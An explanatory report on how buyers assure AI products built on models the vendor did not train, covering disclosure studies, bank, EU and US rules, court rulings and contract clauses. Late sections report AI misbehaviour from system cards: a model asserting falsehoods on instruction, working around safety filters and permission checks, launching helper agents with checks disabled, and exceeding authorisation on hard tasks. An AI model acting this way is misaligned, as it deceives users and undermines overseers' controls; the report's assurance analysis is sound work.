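# Assuring AI products built on models the vendor did not train

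## The firms involved and the checks they rely on

Many organisations buy AI products from firms that did not train the model inside them. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from huge quantities of text to produce text in reply to a request. Few software firms can afford to train a leading model, so most rent access to one from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, build a product around it and sell the product. The buyer has to decide whether the product is good enough and safe enough to use, but usually neither the buyer nor the supplier can look inside the model.

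Hospitals and insurers commonly buy generative AI from outside suppliers. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimates from 2,203 hospitals' survey answers that in 2025, 77% used generative AI, which is software that produces new text or other content. Of those, 85% had tools from third-party developers, 61% had tools from the supplier of their electronic health records, and 29% had developed some themselves. In Europe, EIOPA (2026), the EU's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds already used generative AI. They relied heavily on outside suppliers, either buying finished products or building on models that others had trained.

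### From the model developer to the buyer

The model developer trained the model and either controls its weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) or has released them for download. A product vendor builds and sells a product around a model it did not train. The buyer, which lawmakers often call the deployer, buys and uses the product. An evaluator from outside both the vendor and the buyer tests or audits the product. The vendor has contracts with the buyer and the developer, but the buyer and the developer may have no contract with each other.

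In a hypothetical example, an insurer buys a claims-enquiry assistant. Policyholders use a chat window on the insurer's website to ask when the money for a burst pipe will arrive, which receipts to send, or whether the policy pays for a hotel during repairs. The vendor wrote the assistant, which calls a model on the model developer's servers for each answer. The insurer expects 200,000 conversations a year, or about 550 a day. The purchase is ambitious by industry standards. Customer-facing tools made up 36% of the uses that insurers reported to EIOPA, and most were still at the proof-of-concept stage.

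The application layer is everything the vendor adds around the model, and a single question passes through most of it. When a policyholder asks whether the insurer has approved a claim for water damage, the vendor's software attaches the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that users normally never see, for example to discuss only the insurer's products and never to promise a payment. A document search adds passages from policy wordings and help pages, and the software sends everything to the model. The model may respond with a request to look up the claim in the claims database, in which case the vendor's software runs the lookup and returns the result. Filters then check the draft answer for problems such as another customer's personal details before it appears on the screen.

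A fault in any of these parts can spoil the answer. The search may fetch last year's policy wording, the lookup tool may have permission to open every customer's file, or a filter may block harmless questions about injuries. None of these faults is in the model, so the developer could not have found them by testing the model alone. The developer can also cause a fault by replacing the model with a newer version, because a system prompt that worked well with the old one may stop working.

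With a model that the developer hosts, as in the insurer's case, the positions of the firms are roughly these:

| Firm | What it can see | What it can change | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The training data, the weights and its own test results; requests to its servers, as far as its contracts allow | The model, the safeguards inside it and the date on which it retires a version | The model by itself, before and after release, but rarely with the insurer's documents and tools |
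| Product vendor | The application layer, and the text that goes into and comes out of the model | The system prompt, document search, tools, filters and choice of model | The whole product, with only black-box access to the model (it can send inputs and read outputs but sees nothing inside) |
| Buyer | The product's answers, its own records, and whatever documents the vendor hands over | Its own documents and settings, who may use the product, and whether to release it | The product in its own setting, with questions from its own customers |
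| Evaluator | What the firm that grants access agrees to show | Nothing, though it can recommend changes | Usually the finished product, through black-box access |

The vendor would be better off with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It could keep the same version in service for as long as it liked, and its engineers could study the model's internals. They would still know only what the developer had chosen to publish about the training data.

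The roles of vendor and buyer can also overlap. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) describes Breeze, a platform on which business customers of the software firm HubSpot set up AI agents by filling in templates. (An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human involvement.) Breeze runs only on OpenAI models. Customers choose whether an action needs human approval, and agents that start automatically can run without it. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, the customer cannot inspect the model, and neither fully knows what the other has contributed. An insurer that configured its assistant on such a platform would take over part of the vendor's job, including part of the testing.

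Organisations that adopt AI tools from other firms need to evaluate them in their own setting, but rarely have the information from the developer to do so, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). For *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, Powell and Oswald (2024) interviewed 28 people in government, industry and academia. They found that suppliers often understand the technology better than their government customers, that suppliers need stronger incentives to be open about it, and that the parties lack a clear consensus on who should carry out which checks. This last problem could also arise at the insurer. The developer might leave testing of the assistant to the vendor, the vendor might assume that the developer has dealt with harmful answers, and the insurer might assume that the two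 have covered everything between them.

### Assurance, quality and safety

Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify a stated level of confidence in a claim about a product. For the insurer, a claim might be that the assistant misstates what a policy covers in no more than one conversation in a thousand. The evidence might be transcripts and grades from a test of several thousand conversations. The argument must connect the evidence to the claim by giving reasons to think that the test questions resemble what policyholders ask, that the graders could recognise a wrong answer, and that the tested model is the one now in service. If any of these is false, even accurate transcripts may lend the claim little support.

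The failure rate in the claim also matters. It is the share of real uses in which the product breaks a stated criterion. At 200,000 conversations a year, a rate of 0.1% means 200 conversations in which a policyholder receives wrong information about cover, and a rate of 1% means 2,000.

Companies often collect evidence without showing how it supports the claim they are making. ICAEW's *Assuring AI foundation models* (2025), an article from the chartered accountants' body for England and Wales, reports an example that Franki Hackett of the accountancy firm Grant Thornton gave at a conference. A company may hold an information security certificate, buy from Microsoft and conclude that all is well. Hackett objected that the risk depends on how the company has set up the model in its own environment. The certificate and the supplier's reputation are evidence, but they don't show how risky that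 setup is.

Powell and Oswald define AI assurance more broadly, as the processes for evaluating and communicating how far a system does everything it should and nothing it should not, fits the values of the organisation that uses it, and suits the particular use. These processes continue throughout the system's life. They call the compiled evidence the assurance case. Ideally the supplier and the customer write it together, but a customer without a relationship with the supplier must gather and assess the evidence itself. The insurer is in both situations, because it can work with the vendor but probably not with the developer.

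Quality means that a product does its task well, and safety means that it does not cause harm. A product can have one without the other. An assistant that answers 98 of every 100 claims questions correctly has high quality, but it may still reveal a stranger's medical details when someone phrases a request oddly, or follow instructions that a fraudster has hidden in an uploaded repair invoice, an attack known as prompt injection. Accuracy tests on ordinary questions would miss both faults, because ordinary policyholders do not behave like that. Conversely, an assistant that answers nearly every question with a telephone number will harm very few people but be of almost no use.

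Some errors count as both mistakes and harms. For example, a policyholder could lose a payment because the assistant gave the wrong deadline for a claim. Before testing, the insurer should decide how to score such cases, since it will presumably tolerate far fewer of them than clumsy or incomplete answers.

Firms also use the word "safety" for different things. Staufer and colleagues observe that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google focus their published evaluations on catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse, while vendors of business platforms treat safety mainly as legal compliance and data security. Either kind of document may cover its own subject very well without showing the insurer whether its assistant will mislead a claimant.

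### The checks available before release

A buyer can draw on six checks, listed here in the order in which it would normally use them:

1. It can read existing evidence, chiefly the vendor's test results and the developer's system card, a document that describes a model or product along with its evaluations and known risks.
2. It can judge certificates, audit reports and the vendor's answers to questionnaires, including SOC 2 reports on a firm's controls and certificates under the AI standards ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1.
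3. It can run an acceptance test, with criteria fixed in advance that the product must meet before the buyer accepts it.
4. It can seek an independent evaluation, in which an outside party tests the finished product, sometimes by red teaming, that is, by deliberately trying to make it fail or misbehave.
5. It can begin with trial use, giving the product to a small group of staff or customers under close supervision.
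6. It can confirm which model is running, for instance by requiring the vendor to use a model snapshot, a fixed and dated version that the vendor can request by name until the developer retires it.

### What vendors disclose about their testing

The amount of evidence a buyer will find at the first of these steps depends on what vendors publish. Staufer and colleagues counted this evidence for 30 prominent AI agents as of 31 December 2025: 12 chat applications, 5 agents that operate a browser or a device, and 13 platforms for business tasks. Seven of the researchers used public documents to fill in 45 fields for each agent, and at least one other annotator reviewed each entry. The team ran no tests of its own and gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries.

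The researchers found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. They could document third-party testing for only three. Four agents had their own system card, as distinct from one for the underlying model. Information was missing most often for the business platforms, the group most similar to the insurer's assistant. In that group, 69 of 104 entries on safety and evaluation (66%) were empty, compared with 44% for chat applications.

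No vendor in the Index that relied on another firm's model had published a system card for its agent or appears among those with documented third-party testing. The four agents with their own system cards are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, and the three with documented third-party testing are Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. All of them come from companies that train their own models. Leon Staufer, quoted in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, said that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by concentrating on the model and disclose little or nothing about the agent built on it. Staufer added that much of the behaviour that matters for safety comes from the agent's planning, tools, memory and policies.

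Vendors may have run tests that these figures miss. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" where they found no public information, and "None" only where they confirmed that there was nothing to find. Only 23% of the companies responded at all, and only four sent substantive comments. The researchers acknowledge that a count based on public sources may miss internal evaluations. For example, a security firm carried out a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) on HubSpot's Breeze, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results. A vendor may also share results with customers under a confidentiality agreement. An empty entry therefore gives the insurer good reason to ask the vendor for its results, but little basis for judging the vendor before it replies.

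The Index also leaves out products like the insurer's, because Staufer and colleagues chose general-purpose agents with many users or an important or highly valued developer, and excluded tools for a single field of work. *AlphaEval* (2026) reports a survey of smaller vendors, conducted between December 2025 and January 2026. It covers 27 AI product companies with ties to a startup accelerator, most of them selling to businesses. About 26% of the companies had no explicit evaluation criteria. A third relied solely on small sets of example answers that staff inspected by hand, and 11% depended entirely on users' feedback after release. Only three companies (11%) had structured test sets with automated evaluation. The sample is small and consists mostly of young firms, and 23 of the 50 companies invited did not answer. Still, a company has little reason to make its own testing sound worse than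 it is, and some vendors publish no results because they have none.

Published evidence also varies in strength. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on third-party assessment of the leading model developers, reports that these assessments differ widely in scope, access and rigour, and that system cards often omit details of method. Companies also frequently update their systems without giving outside assessors access to assess them again, so a buyer may be reading an honest account of a product that has since changed.

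### What buyers do

Surveys of buyers use different questions, so their percentages are hard to compare. The broadest is the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), which AB magazine describes as drawing on 804 executives, academics and cybersecurity leaders in 92 countries. The Forum asked whether the respondent's organisation had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, and 64% said yes, up from 37% a year earlier. That 64% includes 40% who review their tools periodically and 24% who assess them only once. A respondent could answer yes on the strength of a short questionnaire. The question also covers only security, so the insurer's assistant could pass a thorough review and still misquote the policy.

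Among European insurers, 49% told EIOPA that they had a dedicated AI policy, compared with a quarter in 2023. Inaccurate output was the risk they cited most often. *Generative AI EU Market Survey* (Mitton and Smith, 2026), a law firm's summary of the findings, lists logging prompts and outputs and checking for consistency among the main ways insurers manage their dependence on other firms' models. Logs help an insurer trace an error after it occurs. They help it decide whether to release a product only if it starts collecting them during a test or trial.

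The law firm Cleary Gottlieb observes in *Managing AI Risk* (2026) that many organisations vet AI vendors under their traditional supplier-risk policies, and argues that AI tools need checks designed for them. This is a general observation, and the firm gives no figure for how many organisations do this.

*Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a 2023 survey of US hospitals. Among those using predictive models, which estimate risks such as a patient's return to hospital, 61% checked the models' accuracy locally and 44% checked for bias. The paper illustrates why local checks matter with a model sold by Epic, a supplier of health-record software, to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested the model, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, far below the performance Epic had advertised.

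MedTech Dive reported from the same research that hospitals that had developed their own models were more likely to check models locally than hospitals that had not. This is awkward because a hospital that buys a model knows less about it to begin with. The difference may be due to resources rather than buying. Well-resourced hospital systems had higher rates of evaluation, and a hospital that can build a model is likely to have the data and staff to test one.

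More recent evidence suggests that buyers now check almost everything in some way. UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026) summarises a survey of health-system executives by a centre at UPMC, a US hospital group, and the firm KLAS Research. In it, 92% said that their organisations evaluate third-party AI tools before deployment. The survey had only 25 respondents, and UPMC has an interest in drawing attention to gaps because it promotes its own platform for testing AI. The 92% also counts different methods equally. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*, a trade-press account of the results, mentions formal test cases with business sign-off, comparison with human work, and limited pilots. Only 11 of the 25 executives said that their organisation had somewhere to test a third-party product. Some found validation difficult when the AI sat inside a vendor's platform, or when they could not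 easily run it on their own data. The insurer will face the same difficulty unless it gets a test copy of the assistant, loaded with its own policy documents, before it signs the contract.

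## What regulators, courts and contracts ask of the buyer

A buyer remains responsible for how it uses an AI product, even when neither it nor the vendor can inspect the model. Regulators rarely prescribe a test, and a vendor's refusal to share information seldom excuses the buyer from checking the product. Before release, the buyer should therefore be able to show what the product is for, how it tested the product and why it found the results good enough. The buyer can gather much of that evidence only if its contract with the vendor allows it.

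### Banks in the United States

US bank supervisors have advised banks on bought-in models since 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk. Model risk is the possibility that a bank will lose money or make bad decisions because it relied on a model's output. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance with a less prescriptive text, SR 26-2.

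*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve SR 26-2) acknowledges that a vendor may withhold its code, data or method, but says that the principles of model risk management still apply and that the bank or an outside party should validate the product. Sound practice includes learning how the vendor designed the model, what data it used and how well the model performs, then checking the outputs against real outcomes. For example, a bank that buys a credit-scoring model may never see the formula, but it can run past borrowers' records through the model and count how many of those rated safe later defaulted.

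Validation generally comes before first use. If an urgent business need leads a bank to start earlier, the agencies advise it to explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and to restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely. The 2011 guidance was stricter, requiring banks to obtain evidence of how the vendor had developed the model and to keep contingency plans in case the vendor's service failed, according to *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. SR 26-2 does not explicitly require such plans.

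None of this applies directly to a chatbot built on a large language model. In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the scope of SR 26-2 because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They tell banks to set controls for such tools through their own risk management and governance practices. Sullivan & Cromwell conclude that the expectations that apply to banks in general still cover these tools.

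SR 26-2 is also not enforceable. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors generative AI, and who inside the bank challenges the results. A bank with no answer could find it hard to defend releasing the product, even if the footnote excludes it from the guidance.

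The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2, announced that the agencies would "in the near future" request information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have issued that request by early December 2026.

In November the OCC (2026) published a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of AI, which the agency now calls "super intelligence" after a recent executive order. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, and it ties the strength of a bank's controls to the consequences of failure. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may therefore need tighter control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

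Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes the records a bank may keep. Before deployment and after any material change, the bank may document what the system should and should not do, which data it can reach, what actions it can take and when a person must step in. The bank may also adapt its validation to a model that comes from a third party or changes continuously. These steps are optional, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Morrison Foerster points out that the framework still shows what examiners may consider.

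PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that regulators had begun to raise AI during routine examinations. CIMCON, a company with a blog on SR 26-2, lists three topics drawn from press reports: whether a system can reach data it should not, whether the bank can shut it down, and whether AI vendors and their subcontractors meet the bank's governance standard. This evidence is second-hand, but the third topic would cover the model developer, which is usually the vendor's subcontractor. State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, and Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use.

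Separate guidance on third-party risk covers a bank's relations with its suppliers. In September 2026 four federal agencies proposed to replace their 2023 version. Under the proposal, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), a bank would remain liable for what its suppliers do when they carry out regulated banking activities. It could, however, accept a supplier that cannot share certain information if it judged that other factors made up for the gap. The agencies would also drop the 2023 lists of points to consider when negotiating contracts, which would leave banks to write their own. The proposal is not final, and the agencies have extended the comment deadline to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *OCC and Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Guidance* (2026).

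### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides duties among the firms in the supply chain. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must give documentation to firms that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must help those firms understand what the model can and cannot do, and cover at least the items in Annex XII. These include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, its architecture and size, the formats and maximum length of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data.

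This right has two large gaps for the insurer. It belongs to the vendor, which builds the system, so an insurer that only uses the assistant must ask the vendor to pass the documents on. Annex XII also does not expressly require test results, so the vendor could receive everything on the list and still not know how often the model misreads a policy wording. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, need not supply this documentation at all unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to class it as a systemic risk.

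The Act calls the legally responsible firm the provider. A vendor that sells an AI system under its own name is the provider of that system, even if another firm trained the model. The vendor does not normally become the provider of the model too. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested that a firm becomes the model's provider when it modifies the model using more than a third of the computing power originally used to train it. Writing a system prompt or adding document search falls far below that threshold.

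Under Article 25, a buyer itself becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not answering questions about home insurance claims, as the insurer's assistant does. If the insurer reconfigured the assistant to score applicants for life insurance, it would take on the provider's duties, including risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment before use. The vendor would have to cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

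Deployers of high-risk systems have lighter duties, set out mainly in Article 26. They must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use, which have to state the accuracy level the provider tested for
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- make sure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, and report serious incidents
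- keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months.

Public bodies and some private deployers, including those that use AI to price life or health insurance, must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they first use a system. Article 26 does not require an acceptance test, but a deployer that has never tried the system on its own cases will struggle to show that its staff can oversee it or recognise when it fails.

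The high-risk duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses. For AI embedded in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation. The duty to document general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, with a longer transition for older models. Since August 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with AI.

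EIOPA's August 2025 opinion covers insurance AI systems outside the high-risk class and holds insurers responsible for the systems they use, whether developed in-house or bought. The insurer therefore cannot treat the later dates as permission to release an untested assistant.

### US federal purchasing

The White House Office of Management and Budget gives US federal agencies more specific instructions. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it under conditions that reflect the intended use and complete an impact assessment. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement but must give reasons.

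The memorandum also requires an agency without access to the source code, model or data to use other test methods, such as sending queries and observing the answers, or giving test data to the vendor and obtaining the results. Sending queries gives stronger evidence, because a vendor that receives the test data in advance can tune the product to it, and the agency has to trust that the vendor reported every result.

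A companion memorandum, M-25-22, directs agencies buying AI to seek contract terms that let them monitor and evaluate a system's performance, and to require notice before a vendor adds new AI features. Vendors may not use an agency's non-public data to train commercial AI without the agency's explicit consent. In December 2025, memorandum M-26-04 added documentation rules for large language models. Agencies must obtain at least an acceptable-use policy, a model, system or data card, resources for users and a way for users to give feedback. They can ask for more, including evaluation results and details of changes made by firms other than the developer.

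The December memorandum implements an executive order on what the administration calls "unbiased AI principles", so much of the extra documentation concerns truthfulness and political neutrality. An agency could not learn from that documentation whether a benefits chatbot gives the right filing deadline. These memoranda bind the agencies, and a vendor takes on the duties only when an agency writes them into a contract. A private buyer can ask for the same terms, but it has less bargaining power than the US government.

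### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a product is a medical device based on its intended use. A general-purpose model with no medical purpose is not a device, but a product built on it may be one if the vendor intends it to diagnose or treat patients. The vendor is then the manufacturer and must support its claims for the finished product, even if it knows little about how the model was trained.

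Changing the model can also create a regulatory problem. A manufacturer generally needs a new FDA clearance for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA has already approved a plan covering that kind of change. A vendor that lets the model's developer swap the model without notice could therefore sell a device that no longer matches the one the FDA cleared. A hospital should ask for the intended use stated in the clearance, the model version the vendor tested and any plan for later changes. Many hospital tools, such as those that handle appointments or billing, are not medical devices, so the hospital cannot rely on FDA review for them.

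### Court rulings on chatbots and vendors

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is an early ruling on a company's responsibility for what its chatbot tells customers. Jake Moffatt wanted to fly to a grandmother's funeral and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Another page on the site said that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused.

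British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal responded that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that customers had no reason to check one page against another, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

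The ruling does not bind other courts, and the tribunal did not consider how to divide responsibility between an airline and a supplier. But the facts are very similar to the insurer's situation. If the assistant gave a policyholder the wrong deadline for a claim, a correct help page elsewhere on the site might not be a defence. Test records could help the insurer argue that it had taken reasonable care, particularly if they covered deadlines. But records showing that the insurer knew about the fault and released the product anyway could count against it.

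A later US case raised the possibility that vendors could also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleged that Workday's software, which many employers use to screen applications, discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the claim to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated part of their hiring decisions to it. In May 2025 the judge let the age claim go forward for a larger group of applicants. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated, and neither released the employers from their own duties. The case gives buyers a reason to expect more cooperation from vendors, but they still have as much reason to test the software themselves.

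### Clauses that make testing possible

If the insurer compensates its policyholders, its contract with the vendor largely determines how much it can recover. The American Banker article states that vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees, and that since January 2026 US insurance companies have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Suppose the assistant costs €100,000 a year and gives wrong information in 1% of its 200,000 conversations. If each of those 2,000 errors cost €500 to put right, the total would be €1 million, of which the vendor would owe at most €100,000. The insurer would pay the rest, so finding the fault before release is worth far more to it than claiming damages afterwards.

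To find the fault, the insurer needs rights it can use before release. The US Treasury Department published a Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework in February 2026 (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026). According to the law firm Lowenstein (2026), the framework expressly covers vendor transparency, document exchange, audit rights and the events that trigger an incident report. The table below lists six clauses for a contract like the insurer's, along with the limits that come from the vendor's dependence on the developer.

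| Clause | What the vendor can promise | What it cannot promise for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance criteria | The product will meet stated pass marks on an agreed test before the insurer accepts it and pays in full | The model will behave the same way on every future question |
| Test access | A working copy with the insurer's documents, enough capacity for thousands of questions, and permission to keep the transcripts | Access to the weights or training data, or permission for attacks that the developer's terms forbid |
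| Named model | The product will use a stated model snapshot, with a recorded version of the system prompt, filters and other settings | The developer will keep that snapshot available indefinitely |
| Notice of changes | A fixed period of notice before the vendor changes the application layer or switches models, with time to retest | Longer notice of a retirement than the developer gives the vendor |
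| Audit rights | Access to the vendor's test results, logs, incident records and list of subcontractors | An inspection of the developer's premises or internal records |
| Remedies | Correction, a return to the previous version where possible, refunds, or an exit without penalty | Compensation from the developer beyond what its own contract with the vendor allows |

Acceptance criteria are of little use unless the insurer can refuse a product that fails them, so the contract should attach the test method and pass marks. A phrase such as "industry-leading accuracy" gives the two sides nothing to measure. The insurer should also avoid a clause under which it accepts the product automatically after, say, 14 days of silence or on first live use. Under such a clause, a small trial with real customers could count as acceptance before the insurer had finished testing.

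The test copy of the assistant should have the same model and application layer as the product the insurer will release, but connect to invented customer records so that an attack can't expose real customers' data. If the insurer wants an outside evaluator to try to break the assistant, the vendor must permit this and check whether the developer's usage policy does too. Without the developer's permission, the developer might mistake the test for real abuse and suspend the vendor's account.

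Named-model and notice clauses work best together. If the vendor may replace the model at will, a test report can be out of date the day after the insurer signs, but a ban on any change puts the vendor in breach when the developer retires the snapshot. As a compromise, the contract can require the vendor to pass on retirement notices within a few days, provide the replacement for testing and keep the old version running for as long as the developer allows. The insurer can then repeat its acceptance test and leave without penalty if the new version fails. It will also need a way to detect unreported changes.

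The vendor can pass on only the rights it has, so the insurer should ask to see the relevant parts of the developer's terms, especially those on model retirement, data use, security incidents and liability. For high-risk systems, Article 25 of the AI Act will strengthen the vendor's position by requiring a written agreement in which component suppliers specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. For other products the vendor has to negotiate, and a small vendor may have to accept the developer's standard terms. The insurer could instead buy access to the model through its own account and have the vendor's software use that account. It would then contract directly with the developer or a cloud company and receive retirement notices itself, but it still could not inspect the model.

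## What tests by the model developer and the vendor show

The insurer can read the developer's and the vendor's test results before testing anything itself. The vendor tests something closer to the finished product than the developer does, but it chose its own tests and wants to make a sale.

### Reading a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September and has more than 200 pages. Anthropic replaced both models with version 5.2 on 9 November (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). But a product may stay on an older model for months, so the insurer needs the card for the version its vendor uses.

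Fable and Mythos have identical weights. Fable has extra safeguards that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity, and it is open to everyone. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it directly. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. It tested Mythos to measure the model's underlying abilities and Fable to find out what ordinary users would experience. A claims assistant would almost certainly run on Fable, so the insurer should check whether each figure describes Fable or Mythos.

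The results fall into three groups:

| What Anthropic tested | Examples from the card | Use to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| The model by itself | Knowledge relevant to biological weapons, finding flaws in software, mathematics, factual questions without documents | Shows general ability and potential for misuse, but little about reading a policy |
| Anthropic's own products | Harmful requests on claude.ai, misuse of the coding agent Claude Code, monitoring of use inside Anthropic | Shows how the model behaves with Anthropic's instructions and controls, which the vendor's product may lack |
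| Conditions that resemble another firm's product | Instructions hidden in material the model reads, system prompts that ask for false statements, office tasks, several languages | Shows which weaknesses to look for in the assistant |

The last group is the most useful. For example, Anthropic found that when a system prompt told Mythos 5.1 to assert something it knew to be false, it complied more often than recent Claude models if it judged the harm to be low. If the vendor's system prompt described every delay as normal processing time, the assistant might repeat this to a policyholder whose claim had been lost. Mythos 5.1 also declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The assistant might therefore guess when its document search finds nothing. The insurer can write test questions for both situations.

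Some of the developer's figures can't be applied directly to another deployment. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very rare cases in which it launched helper agents with those checks disabled. These made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. The insurer can't multiply that rate by its 200,000 conversations and expect fewer than 20 such incidents a year, because Anthropic's staff give the model different work, with different tools and permissions.

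A perfect score needs the same caution. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorised to do. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. On 9 September, six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

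### Why a result may not carry over to the product

A test result depends on the model, the instructions, documents, tools and filters around it, and the questions it received. The vendor changes most of these when it builds a product, and each change can alter the result.

The vendor begins by writing a different system prompt. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A vendor that writes its own prompt doesn't automatically get that improvement, and its prompt can also make the model behave worse. In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages, some praising Hitler. xAI traced the fault to a software update that restored old instructions, including one to be unafraid of offending people. The update was live for about 16 hours, and xAI said the underlying model had not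 changed.

Documents can also change a model's behaviour, even when they are harmless. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put more than 5,000 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without a document search. Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without documents and 9.2% with them. Most of the other models also became less safe. Some unsafe answers came from safe models that had received only safe documents, so a vendor could not have prevented them just by removing unsafe documents from its library. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But if a developer tested a new model only without documents, the model's refusal rate is weak evidence for the insurer about an assistant that reads policy wordings before every answer.

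Tools add faults of their own. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the newer system card on an exercise in which teams of specialists used the model on difficult scientific tasks. The teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to particular product surfaces and tool use, and not necessarily to the model's ability. Anthropic organised this exercise and used its own model, so a vendor that connects the same model to an old claims database may well have more trouble.

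Filters can hide a weakness in the model behind them. The nonprofit SecureBio received early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and tested versions with the same underlying model but different safeguards. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), every version with full production safeguards refused SecureBio's requests for help in evading biological screening. When OpenAI switched off the separate filters, an early version rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request even without the filters. A buyer that had seen only the first result would have overestimated how often the model refused without filters. An insurer has little reason to worry about biology, but it should ask which safeguards are part of the model, which the developer runs on its servers and which the vendor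 must build.

A developer's filters can also change the quality of an answer. Anthropic says on its product page for *Claude Fable 5.2* that it automatically routes many flagged queries about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. Few claims enquiries should trigger this, but queries to a laboratory product might trigger it often, and its users would then get weaker answers than they would expect from the system card.

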